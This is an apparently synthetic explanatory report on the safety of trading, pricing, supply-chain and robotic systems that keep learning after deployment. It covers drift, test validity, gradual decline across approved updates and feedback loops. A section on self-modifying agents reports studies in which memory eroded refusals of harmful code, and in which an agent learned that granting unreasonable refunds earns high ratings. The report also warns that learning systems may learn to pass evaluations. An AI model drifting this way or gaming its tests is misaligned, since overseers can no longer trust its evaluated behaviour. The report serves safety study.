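# Safety of trading, pricing, supply-chain and robotic systems that keep learning after deployment

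## What does it mean for a system to keep learning after deployment?

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Training fits the program to past examples by setting numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to new observations. For most products, training ends before release, but some keep learning while people rely on them.

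Four invented examples illustrate the range of systems this report covers. A trading algorithm buys and sells shares for a firm and adjusts its orders as the market moves. A shop's pricing engine sets the price of a desk lamp every morning. A warehouse's ordering system decides each night how many cases of each product to request from suppliers. A robot arm on a packing line picks up jars and adjusts how hard it grips them. All four act without a person approving each step, and an engineer could build any of them with or without the ability to learn during use.

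Regulators call this property adaptiveness. Recital 12, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, describes it as self-learning capabilities that allow a system to change while in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definition of AI is widely used, gives the examples of recommender systems that adjust to one person's preferences and voice recognition that adjusts to one person's speech. Both texts treat adaptiveness as optional for an AI system.

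### From frozen systems to online learning

A frozen system keeps its learned parameters fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a large language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, so users get the same model that the evaluators tested.

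The outputs of a frozen system can still change because its inputs change, even though the rule it applies to them does not. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, describes a trading algorithm whose predicted price keeps moving because it receives live data from the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell). One way to check whether a system has learned is to give it the same recorded inputs on two different dates. A frozen system gives the same answer both times, or the same spread of answers if it has some randomness built in, while a system that has learned in between may answer differently.

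Scheduled retraining means fitting a new version of a model at intervals and releasing it as a replacement. AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, which reports on a 2022 investigation of a sample of high-frequency trading firms, found that 80 to 100 per cent of their equity and futures algorithms had a machine-learning component and that the firms regularly updated the weights. Those updates could have come from scheduled retraining, so the finding does not by itself show that any model was learning while it traded. The difference between scheduled retraining and online learning is partly a matter of degree. A warehouse that fits a new forecasting model every quarter and checks it before use has a nearly frozen system. If it fits a new model every night and installs it automatically, the system is close to online learning, at least for anyone who has to vouch for its behaviour.

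A system can also change its behavior without changing its parameters, by reading its own stored history or notes. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, describes this as a change in the policy, the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes. The policy changes because the memory has changed, while the model stays the same.

A frozen model's behaviour can change a good deal in use if the model has a memory. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a frozen model 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. After every conversation the model wrote a short rule about what to do in a given situation, and it could search its rules on later attempts. When it was told only whether it had been right or wrong, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same model without the memory. When it also received the correct solution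 after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. An ordinary deployment would probably gain less, because the three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, the feedback contained no errors and the same tasks were repeated.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count this as continual learning, because an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. The distinction matters for repair, although the system that Tablan and colleagues used also derives new rules from clusters of old ones, so deleting one note may leave the rules derived from it in place. The distinction matters less to someone standing next to the robot arm, because the arm behaves differently either way.

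Online learning updates a model's parameters from live data while the model is in use. The Oxford example is a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so after six months it is no longer the model that anyone tested. Researchers on continual learning now study online learning alongside other ways for a system to learn from experience. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts methods by whether experience changes the text given to a model, its parameters or its external memory, and the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) classifies them similarly.

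Each of the four invented systems could sit anywhere on this range:

| System | Frozen | Scheduled retraining | Adaptation through memory | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | One price forecaster reads live data | A new forecaster every weekend | Consults a log of how past orders fared | Weights change after each trade |
| Pricing engine | One fixed formula for demand | A new formula every quarter | Looks up its notes on past promotions | Estimates change after each day's sales |
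| Ordering system | One fixed sales forecast model | A new model every month | Reads its notes on late suppliers | Weights change with each delivery and sale |
| Robot arm | One grip controller for all jars | A new controller at each service | Recalls the force that last held this jar | Controller changes after each grasp |

How much real systems keep learning after deployment is harder to establish. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, states that AI with greater autonomy and adaptive behaviour is "not currently observed in market-facing applications". The board is a private body led by market participants, and the review draws on discussions with its members, so the finding reflects what firms say about their own systems.

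### One price over three rounds

Suppose the pricing engine learns online. The lamp costs the shop £12, and the engine may charge £20 or £22. Its reward, the number that learning is meant to increase, is the day's profit on lamps. The engine keeps a running estimate of daily profit at each price, starting at £80 for the lower price and £70 for the higher. Its policy is to charge whichever price has the higher estimate, except that on one day in ten, chosen at random, it tries the other. Every evening it moves the estimate for the price it charged halfway towards that day's profit.

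On the first day the engine charges £20. Nine lamps sell at a profit of £8 each, and the £72 total lowers its profit estimate for that price from £80 to £76. The second day is one of the random ones, and the engine charges £22. Nine lamps sell again, at a profit of £10 each, and the £90 total raises the estimate for the higher price from £70 to £80. £22 now has the higher estimate, so the policy selects it on the third day. Only seven lamps sell, and the £70 profit lowers the estimate to £75. On the fourth day the price returns to £20, unless there is another random trial.

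This is about the smallest possible case of reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. The trial on the second day is exploration, an action with an uncertain result taken in order to learn from it. Without it, the engine would have kept charging £20 for as long as its estimate for that price stayed above £70, and would have collected no evidence about £22. One good day was enough to move the price, and the engine had no way to determine whether £22 was a better price or rain had kept people in the shop.

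Exploration costs money when a trial turns out badly. *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024) studies a way to limit that cost, in which a pricing method first learns a reasonable policy and then experiments only near the best policy it has found. When the robot arm explores, it tries a grip that may drop or break the jar.

Larger systems replace the two estimates with a model of many parameters, and they have to link each action to results that arrive later. The AFM gives the example of a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell. Its model learns that in a certain state of the order book, a buy order at the fifth-best price has contributed most to profitable trading, so it places one. In the price-forecasting algorithms that the AFM actually found in use, a programmer still specified what to do when the forecast rose. With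 reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a list of permitted actions and does not know beforehand which one the model will take.

Reinforcement learning and online learning are different, though people easily confuse them. A firm can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before release, while a sales forecaster can update its weights on live data without any trial and error. None of the firms in the AFM's sample used reinforcement learning in 2022, though most thought it might become a promising technique.

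### Drift in the world and drift in the system

Environmental drift is a change in the world that makes past data a poorer guide. Sometimes only the inputs change. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses socio-economic facts to make predictions about its customers while its customer base gradually shifts. In the case of the lamp shop, students might move into the neighbourhood. The shop would then have more student customers, but they would react to a £22 lamp as students always have. If X is what the system observes and Y is the outcome, P(X) has changed but P(Y | X), the chance of each outcome given the input, has not.

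At other times the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), changes. For example, when a rival opens across the road and sells the same lamp for £18, the same customers on the same weekday will no longer pay £22. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, reports that a change in inputs is usually called virtual drift and a change in the relation is called real drift.

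The term "virtual drift" is misleading, because a change in the inputs alone can ruin a model's accuracy. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, a US Navy project, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) trained a small image classifier on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It scored 100 per cent on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but 22 per cent on digits rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Essentially only the inputs had changed, since a seven on its side is still a seven.

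That result complicates the advice in *What Changed?* (2026), which recommends retraining when the relation has changed, but reweighting the existing data or collecting more when the inputs have changed. It argues that retraining in the second case wastes labelled examples and can make the model's stated probabilities less accurate. This seems right for a model that has already learned the relation across both old and new inputs, but the Navy classifier had learned it only for a narrow band of angles and needed new examples. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* calls the connection between a model's errors, its adaptation and real drift "rather vague" and heavily dependent on the type of model.

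Drift can also be abrupt, gradual or recurring, though definitions differ on whether recurring change counts. The same survey includes old patterns that return with the seasons, while *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) restricts drift to unforeseeable change, which excludes hotter summers and cooler winters. In practice much depends on whether the system has the date among its inputs, because without it an ordering system cannot anticipate the changes in demand that come each December.

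Behavioural drift is a change in a system's behaviour caused by its own learning, and it can happen even when nothing outside the system changes. Suppose the robot arm loses reward each time it drops a jar, and no sensor detects hairline cracks. Over some weeks its grip gradually tightens, even though the jars and the line stay the same. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) makes a related distinction between drift in the data and drift caused by the algorithm's own choices, and notes that the latter affects learning in the same way as a changed relation in the data would.

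A system's learning and the changes in its environment can affect each other. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* treats environments that change because of the system's earlier actions as a separate case. A trading algorithm that pushes up a price and then learns from the higher price is in this kind of feedback loop.

### Why firms want adaptation

The world keeps changing after a system is frozen. If the shop had fixed its pricing engine the day before the rival opened, the engine would have kept charging £22 while customers went to the rival. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) notes that a growing number of firms in travel, entertainment, retail and platform services have moved to pricing algorithms, mainly to adjust prices as market conditions change. These algorithms may combine data on prices, sales volumes, stock and customers'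 responsiveness, all of which go out of date.

A system that keeps learning does not always keep up with change. When Goodman and colleagues retrained classifiers on incoming images, accuracy improved where the images changed slowly but stayed almost the same where they changed quickly. This result is suggestive at most, because the experiment used toy images and three runs per setting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of updating a language model and found none that suited every kind of change. Methods that rewrote the prompt fitted new material quickly but then did worse on later tasks, while methods that trained the model on its own earlier outputs preserved its knowledge but had trouble replacing outdated facts.

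Practical drawbacks affect which form of adaptation a firm picks. Tablan and colleagues note that updating the weights requires training infrastructure, can make the model forget earlier skills, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks with every update. Adapting through memory reduces all three problems. But it reduces the evaluation work only if nobody re-evaluates the system when its memory changes, which is an uncomfortable reason to prefer it.

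### The harms at stake and their speed

How fast harm builds up depends on how long a system takes to learn a harmful behaviour and how long that behaviour then takes to do damage. The speeds below are rough inferences from how often each kind of system acts and how soon the effects show, not measured rates of injury or loss.

The robot arm can injure people. Its grip may tighten over weeks and then crush a hand in a fraction of a second, before anyone can reach a stop button.

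A trading algorithm can lose its owner a lot of money in seconds or minutes because it may send many orders before a person looks at the screen. Those orders can also disrupt the market for everyone else. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two large dealers each use a reinforcement-learning agent to quote corporate bond prices. Both agents react to the same signals and withdraw their offers at the same moment, causing "sharp, short-lived price dislocations". FMSB also notes that flash crashes, sudden price collapses that may reverse within minutes, have already occurred for reasons unrelated to AI.

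When a seller overcharges by £2 for a lamp, each buyer loses little and may never notice, but the losses add up over months or years of sales. A 2023 OECD paper reports competition authorities' concern that self-learning algorithms could reach collusive outcomes without anyone programming them to. Collusion here means high prices that last because rivals would punish a firm that undercut them.

If a store's ordering system learns from one unusual week to order too little, the shelves look normal until the existing stock runs down, then stay empty until a corrected order arrives. Delivery may take a day or two for bread, but it can take months for goods that come by sea.

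## Why does testing before release say less about a system that keeps learning?

Suppose a manufacturer tests a robot arm before delivery by having it grip 10,000 jars, and it breaks none. Six months later, the arm is working on the buyer's packing line and has adjusted its controller after every grip. The test covered the controller as it was before those adjustments, so the buyer may no longer be able to rely on the result.

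A test samples how one version of a system behaves under one range of conditions. The maker used dry, room-temperature jars from a few suppliers in its tests and kept the controller fixed throughout. After the first learning update, the arm runs a new controller that nobody has tested. The test results apply to the new controller only if something limits how far its behaviour can differ from the old one's.

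The original test still provides some evidence after the system changes. After one update, a robot arm's controller will probably grip almost as it did in the test. But small updates add up, and even one can have a large effect. After thousands of updates, the buyer needs evidence that the arm still behaves as it did on the test rig.

### What 10,000 clean trials establish

If the arm breaks a jar with probability p on each grip, and the grips are independent, the chance of n grips without a breakage is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95 per cent upper bound on the breakage rate, meaning that at any higher rate the chance of n grips without a breakage would be below 5 per cent. For 10,000 grips without a breakage, the bound is 0.03 per cent, or three broken jars in 10,000 grips.

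The bound applies only to the version tested, and repeating the test for every new version soon becomes impractical. At ten seconds a grip, 10,000 grips take nearly 28 hours, so an arm that updates every night would receive its next update before one rig had finished testing the previous one.

Bounding the effect of an update takes less work than repeating the full test. An update can add failures only in cases where the new controller acts differently from the old one, so the new failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of cases in which the two differ. If the maker feeds both controllers recordings of 10,000 jars and their commands match every time, that share is at most 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If earlier tests limited the old failure rate to 0.03 per cent with the same confidence, the new rate is at most 0.06 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence.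 In practice an update is likely to change many commands slightly. The maker then has to decide how large a difference counts, and show separately that anything smaller is harmless.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has so far only sketched a rule of this kind, which it calls drift bounds. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and drifting too far would trigger a new evaluation. The initiative also warns that a system that keeps learning during evaluation may learn to pass the tests. Evaluators can avoid this by switching learning off during the test, but the result then applies only to the version they tested.

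### Which parts of a safety case survive an update

Developers of safety-critical machinery often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York examine what happens to a safety case when a developer retrains the system's machine-learning model. They start from their own method for building a safety case, which covers, in order, the safety requirements, the training data, the learned model, its tests and deployment.

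A safety case for the robot arm might claim that grip force must stay below a certain limit, that the training jars resemble those on the line, that the controller kept to the limit in tests, and that sensors would detect a failure in use. Retraining doesn't change the limit, but it undermines the claim about the tests, which were run on a different model. The developer also has to justify any new training data, and the sensors may need new alarm settings if normal grips now produce different readings. Picardi and colleagues note that even a small change in the data can affect a model unpredictably, so under current practice the developer repeats the whole assessment.

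The paper proposes repeating only the affected parts of the assurance work, and calls this transfer assurance. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which a developer keeps most layers of a neural network fixed and retrains the rest. Evidence that the original images were labelled correctly, for example, would still be valid. The paper suggests that the fixed layers may not need new assurance work either. That seems doubtful for test results, because the retrained layers can use the fixed layers' output in a new way, and only a test of the whole network would show this. The paper describes the process but does not measure how much work it would save.

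The approach of Picardi and colleagues covers only offline retraining, where a developer fits a new model away from the live system. They state that they do not yet have a strategy for models that learn incrementally. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest giving version numbers to the specifications of what each component assumes and should deliver, and revising them along with the model, its data and the evidence from operation. An operator could then at least see which claims belong to which version, but someone would still have to produce the evidence for each version's claims.

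### Decline across approved updates

A system can slowly get worse even if a firm checks every update. The firm might accept any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the current version, because smaller differences are hard to measure. Ten updates in a row could then each lose a point and pass, and the arm would fail on eleven jars in every hundred instead of one (a drop in its success rate from 99 to 89 per cent).

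Checks can also miss harmful updates. If a check passes 5 per cent of them, the chance that at least one of 50 harmful updates gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If only five of the 50 updates were harmful, the chance would be about 23 per cent. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely if every check uses the same test jars, because a defect that those jars cannot reveal would pass every time.

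If each new drug wins approval by being not much worse than the last one, then becomes the standard for the next, quality can gradually decline. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same process for diagnostic software. In each round, a manufacturer proposes a new version, and an automatic rule decides whether to release it. The rule compares the new version with a reference version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. It approves the new version if a statistical test indicates that neither score has fallen by more than 0.05 and at least one has risen.

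Feng and colleagues designed a simulation to provoke bio-creep. Each proposed update lowered one score by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, with the two scores switching roles each time, so every two updates left both scores lower. They ran the simulation 50 times, with 200 rounds in each run, and compared several choices of reference version. They then tried the same rules on other patterns of updates. The table gives average sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

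| Rule | Proposals slowly worsen | Proposals improve, then fall and rise in turn | Proposals learn from growing data | Ranking of versions keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.773 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 | – |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 | – |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.633 |

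A dash means that Feng and colleagues did not report a result for that rule.

Comparing each proposed update with the last approved version let through about nine updates per run in the first simulation, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. Comparing with the original version prevented that, but in the second simulation it allowed an improved system to lose about half of its gains. The strictest rule compared each proposal with every version approved so far and limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. It did well in the first three simulations.

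An online learner with no check on its updates corresponds to a rule that approves every update. In the first simulation, that rule always ended with a useless classifier, but in the third it reached high accuracy sooner than any other rule. The harm from unchecked learning therefore depends heavily on what the updates are like, and the simulations cannot show which pattern real systems follow.

Feng and colleagues concede that no automatic rule can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts re-examine the software every couple of years. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), adds that these limits hold only if the data distribution does not change.

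### How new learning damages old behaviour

Suppose a robotic arm sets its grip force by multiplying a jar's weight by one learned number, which needs to be 3 for glass jars and 2 for plastic ones. The arm passes its tests on glass jars. After release, it handles only plastic jars for six weeks, and the learned number falls from 3 to 2. When glass jars return, the arm grips them too weakly and drops them.

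A neural network with many parameters could store both rules. But an update computed from plastic jars doesn't penalise mistakes on glass, so it can change the parameters that the glass rule depends on. Researchers call the resulting loss of the old rule catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to mix old data with the new, which helps preserve the behaviour that the old data cover. Behaviour that matters only in rare emergencies is especially likely to be forgotten, because ordinary work produces few examples of it. The Oxford initiative similarly points out that continual learning would change the same weights that store a language model's safety training.

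Networks can also lose the ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) reports that networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Resetting a small fraction of little-used units throughout training preserved their ability to learn. A trial in which a robotic arm adapts well during its first month therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence that it will still adapt well in its third year.

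### Experiments on agents that modify themselves

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language-model agents, which use tools such as browsers and code editors to carry out tasks, behave less safely as they modify themselves. The groups ran these tests in simulations and on benchmarks. In most of them, the model's weights stayed fixed and the agent adapted through memory or by writing its own tools and instructions.

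Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and store the strategies it drew from them. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent with the stored strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, and the other 25 per cent now ended in neither a refusal nor a success. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

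The same group examined models that had changed their own weights by training on coding tasks they generated. All became less safe, and two that the group tracked over 200 training steps did so gradually. In contrast, the safety of a simulated customer-service agent with a memory held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. If sudden changes like this are common, a monthly test could miss weeks of bad behaviour, but this result comes from one scenario, with ten test queries at each check.

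A system can become less safe even when it learns only from harmless experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from benign tasks. In a simulated household, the success rate for harmful instructions then rose for every model, from a range of 15.6 to 30.1 per cent to a range of 21.2 to 39.0 per cent.

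To test whether longer prompts caused this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour was 37 per cent at the start, 51 per cent with memories and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. They attribute the decline in safety to the memories' content, which mostly covers how to finish a task and seldom when to stop. However, some of the decline reflects greater competence. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the memory mainly corrected the agent's output format, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. Storing refusals as well limited the decline, but the agents then refused more harmless requests.

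*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying assistant with a copy that could not modify itself. The researchers searched for safety tests that the copies passed, so it is misleading to compare failures on the resulting 720 tests (316 for the self-modifying assistants, none for the copies). Across all 3,435 candidate tests that the search produced, the self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 (32 per cent) and the copies 833 (24 per cent). This gap may still be too wide, because the search kept rewriting tasks towards ones that only the self-modifying assistant would fail. In 242 cases only the copy failed, so some self-modification may have made the assistant safer.

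These rates do not apply to a pricing engine or a grip controller, which are not trained to refuse requests. But such systems may change in a similar way. The agents learned from success at ordinary tasks, and their behaviour changed in situations that those tasks did not cover.

### When freezing is worse

Test results can also stop applying to a system that has been frozen. A result covers one version of the system under a range of conditions, and freezing fixes only the version. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, whose safety case no longer applies once a child speaks to it. They also describe an object classifier that is acceptable because it is right 87 per cent of the time and encounters the object only about once in ten hours. If it encountered the object every hour, errors would be ten times as frequent, even with the same model.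 On this view, a system that keeps learning at least has a chance of adjusting to such changes.

In the third simulation by Feng and colleagues, the model that never updated finished with a sensitivity of 0.574, while the others exceeded 0.95. This seems to support the reply, but the gain came from having more data. The model that never updated had learned from only about 20 observations, and the simulated patients did not change over time. In the fourth simulation, where the ranking of versions kept changing, even the strictest rule did worse than never updating. Part of the gap in the table depends on when the simulation stopped, but averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was still 0.687 with updates and 0.712 without. Similarly, in the US Navy experiment with rotated digits, retraining helped where the images changed slowly and hardly at all where they changed quickly.

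Letting a system keep learning is therefore easier to justify than freezing it when the system learns much faster than conditions change, and when live data soon show whether it is meeting the standard that matters. An ordering system that requests too much bread can use data on unsold loaves to correct its orders within days, while a frozen forecast would repeat the mistake until someone replaced it.

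The case for freezing a system, rather than letting it keep learning, is stronger when the harm is rare or the feedback does not record it. A robotic arm on a packing line gets plenty of data on dropped jars and hopefully none on crushed hands, so it can improve steadily at the task it is scored on while becoming more dangerous. Scheduled retraining is a compromise that gives the maker time to test each new version but leaves the old one in use meanwhile.

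Picardi and colleagues also mention restricting where the system operates instead of retraining it. A factory can keep unfamiliar jars off the line until the maker has tested the arm on them, so the original evidence still applies. A shop cannot control the market its pricing engine operates in this way, because it cannot stop a rival from opening nearby.

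## How can a system be misled by the data it learns from?

A shop's own systems can also change the market they learn from. A pricing engine records how many lamps sell at the price it charged, but not how many would have sold at other prices. If an ordering system forecasts strong sales for a product, the shop may give that product a bigger display, which then raises sales. Customers and competitors shape the data too, and some of them gain when a system learns the wrong thing.

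### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the lamp shop forecasts its sales every Monday and gives lamps more display space when the forecast is higher. With no display it would sell 10 lamps a week, and every lamp in the forecast adds e sales:

sales = 10 + e × forecast

Each Sunday the shop retrains in the simplest possible way, by using that week's sales as the next forecast.

If e is 0.5, a first forecast of 10 leads to 15 sales, a forecast of 15 leads to 17.5, and both forecasts and sales settle at 20. If e is 1.1, the same first forecast leads to 21 sales, then 33.1, then 46.4, and sales pass 100 in the seventh week. A real shop would eventually run out of floor space or customers, and sales would stop growing at that limit.

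Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, work out when repeated retraining settles down. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their condition uses these quantities:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and θₜ for the parameters after t rounds of retraining.
- z is one observation, and D(θ) is the distribution of observations that results when the model with parameters θ is in use.
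- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a number for how badly the model does on z.
- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.)
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
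- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, its minimum curvature. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point.

Each round of retraining chooses the parameters that fit the previous model's data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

If ε < γ/β, the models converge to a single stable point, a model that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For the lamps, with squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2 and ε equals e, so the condition is e < 1.

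A loop can meet this condition and still distort a forecast badly. The lamp forecast settles at 10/(1 − e), which is twice the undisplayed sales when e is 0.5 and ten times those sales when e is 0.9. A higher e also slows convergence. Starting from 10, the forecast comes within one lamp of its final value after four rounds when e is 0.5 and after 43 when e is 0.9, so a shop might see its forecasts climb for most of a year without knowing whether they would ever level off.

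The assumptions are also demanding. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if strong convexity, smoothness or low sensitivity is missing, and Perdomo and colleagues construct examples of failure for each case. Squared error meets the convexity requirement when the model is a single number, but generally not when the model has several inputs, and neural networks do not meet it either. The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a firm deploys it, which may not hold if, for example, a new competitor opens nearby. A firm seldom knows ε, so it would have to estimate how strongly its customers respond before it could check whether sensitivity is low enough.

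### Forecasts that trigger an action

Sensitivity is not low when a forecast triggers an action at a cutoff, because a small change in the forecast can then reverse the outcome. Suppose a warehouse pays for express delivery whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is 50 per cent or more, and express delivery always prevents the shortage. A forecast of 100 per cent leads to a week without a shortage. Retraining on that week gives a forecast of 0 per cent, so the warehouse does not use express delivery and runs out of stock. Retraining on the shortage returns the forecast to 100 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues use the same arithmetic, but not the warehouse example, to show that a stable model may not exist.

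*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to reach a stable outcome when a model's predictions change the data it learns from. The result uses regret, which is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight on the same data. Suppose a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If the operator then picks at random among the T models the learner has produced, the mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would beat it by more than Regret(T)/T on the data the mixture produces. The result needs no assumption about how the world responds to the model, and it covers common methods such as gradient descent.

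In the warehouse, a learner that averages all past weeks would put the chance of a shortage at around 50 per cent. Express deliveries would go out in about half the weeks and the shelves would run empty in the other half, even though no fixed forecast would have fitted those weeks better. A system that always forecast a shortage would be wrong every week, because the deliveries triggered by its forecasts would prevent the shortages. Retraining that system to make it more accurate would remove the warnings that were preventing the harm.

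### Stable models that perform badly

Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss once its own influence is counted. Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 60 per cent plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. Retraining settles on the stable forecast of about 63 per cent, which matches how often heads then comes up. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 70 per cent, even though heads then comes up only 65 per cent of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. The error falls only from 0.232 to 0.230 here, but tuning a system on the errors it produces over many rounds would reward steering the outcome, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.

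When the model's influence is weak and the loss is well behaved, the stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss, and that retraining can converge to it.

A small trading example has the same structure. An algorithm buys s units, and its own buying raises the price by 0.75s. Its paper profit is s times the price rise, minus a cost of s²/2. If it buys 4 units, the price rises by 3 and it makes 12 − 8 = 4. The algorithm is then retrained on the assumption that the price will rise by 3 however much it buys, which makes 3 units the best purchase. Buying 3 units raises the price by only 2.25, so the next purchase is 2.25 units. Purchases keep shrinking towards zero, where the profit is also zero and any other position would earn more. An algorithm that allowed for its own effect on the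 price would buy as much as its limits permitted, which is one way that learned market manipulation could begin.

### Wrong prices that the sales figures confirm

Even when its forecasts don't affect customers, a learner can settle on a wrong answer if it stops collecting the data that would correct it. Suppose a shop sells a digital guide that costs nothing to copy. At a price of £p it sells 100 − 10p copies a day, so the best price is £5, which brings in £250. But the seller believes daily sales are 60 − 4.286p, which would make £7 the best price, with 30 sales. At £7 the shop does sell 30 copies, so the seller sees no error in its forecast and keeps earning £40 a day less than it could.

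Many other wrong beliefs would survive in the same way:

| Seller's belief about daily sales | Price charged | Expected sales | Actual sales | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 − 4.286p | £7 | 30 | 30 | £210 |
| 100 − 10p (correct) | £5 | 50 | 50 | £250 |
| 120 − 15p | £4 | 60 | 60 | £240 |

For every price between £0 and £10, the seller could hold a belief about demand that makes that price look best and that sales at that price would confirm. An alarm that compares forecast with actual sales would not go off in any of these cases. The seller has learned how much it sells at one price but is wrong about how sales change with price, and only sales at a different price would reveal the error.

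Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, study a seller who re-estimates demand after every period and then charges whatever price currently looks best. For linear demand with random noise, they prove that there is some chance the price never converges to the best one, which researchers call incomplete learning. The proof covers only the case where the price sticks at the highest level the seller allows. They concede that this may be very unlikely and that a manager would notice and raise the limit. Their simulations suggest a worse problem, in which the price settles inside the allowed range but practically always at the wrong level.

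*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) shows how a seller can stop learning which of two possible demand curves is correct. In one example, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second, where p is the price. The best prices are 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where a customer buys half the time under either, so neither a sale nor a refusal at that price is evidence for one curve over the other. If the seller becomes 67 per cent confident in the second curve, the price that looks best is 1, so the seller keeps charging it and that confidence never changes.

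Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear curves the seller's confidence can approach this point but never cross it. A seller who starts at 50 per cent is therefore certain to get stuck if the second curve is the true one, and their formula gives a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck if the first is. If each curve is equally likely, three such sellers in four never find the best price. In another example, with S-shaped curves, the best-looking price jumps over the crossing point as confidence changes, and the seller learns the truth quickly. Always charging the best-looking price can therefore work, but a firm would need to know a good deal about its demand curve to be sure that it will.

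*Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) reproduces the same problem outside shops, in a numerical example where an electricity utility sets the prices it pays customers to use less power when supply is tight (demand response).

### What deliberate price variation costs

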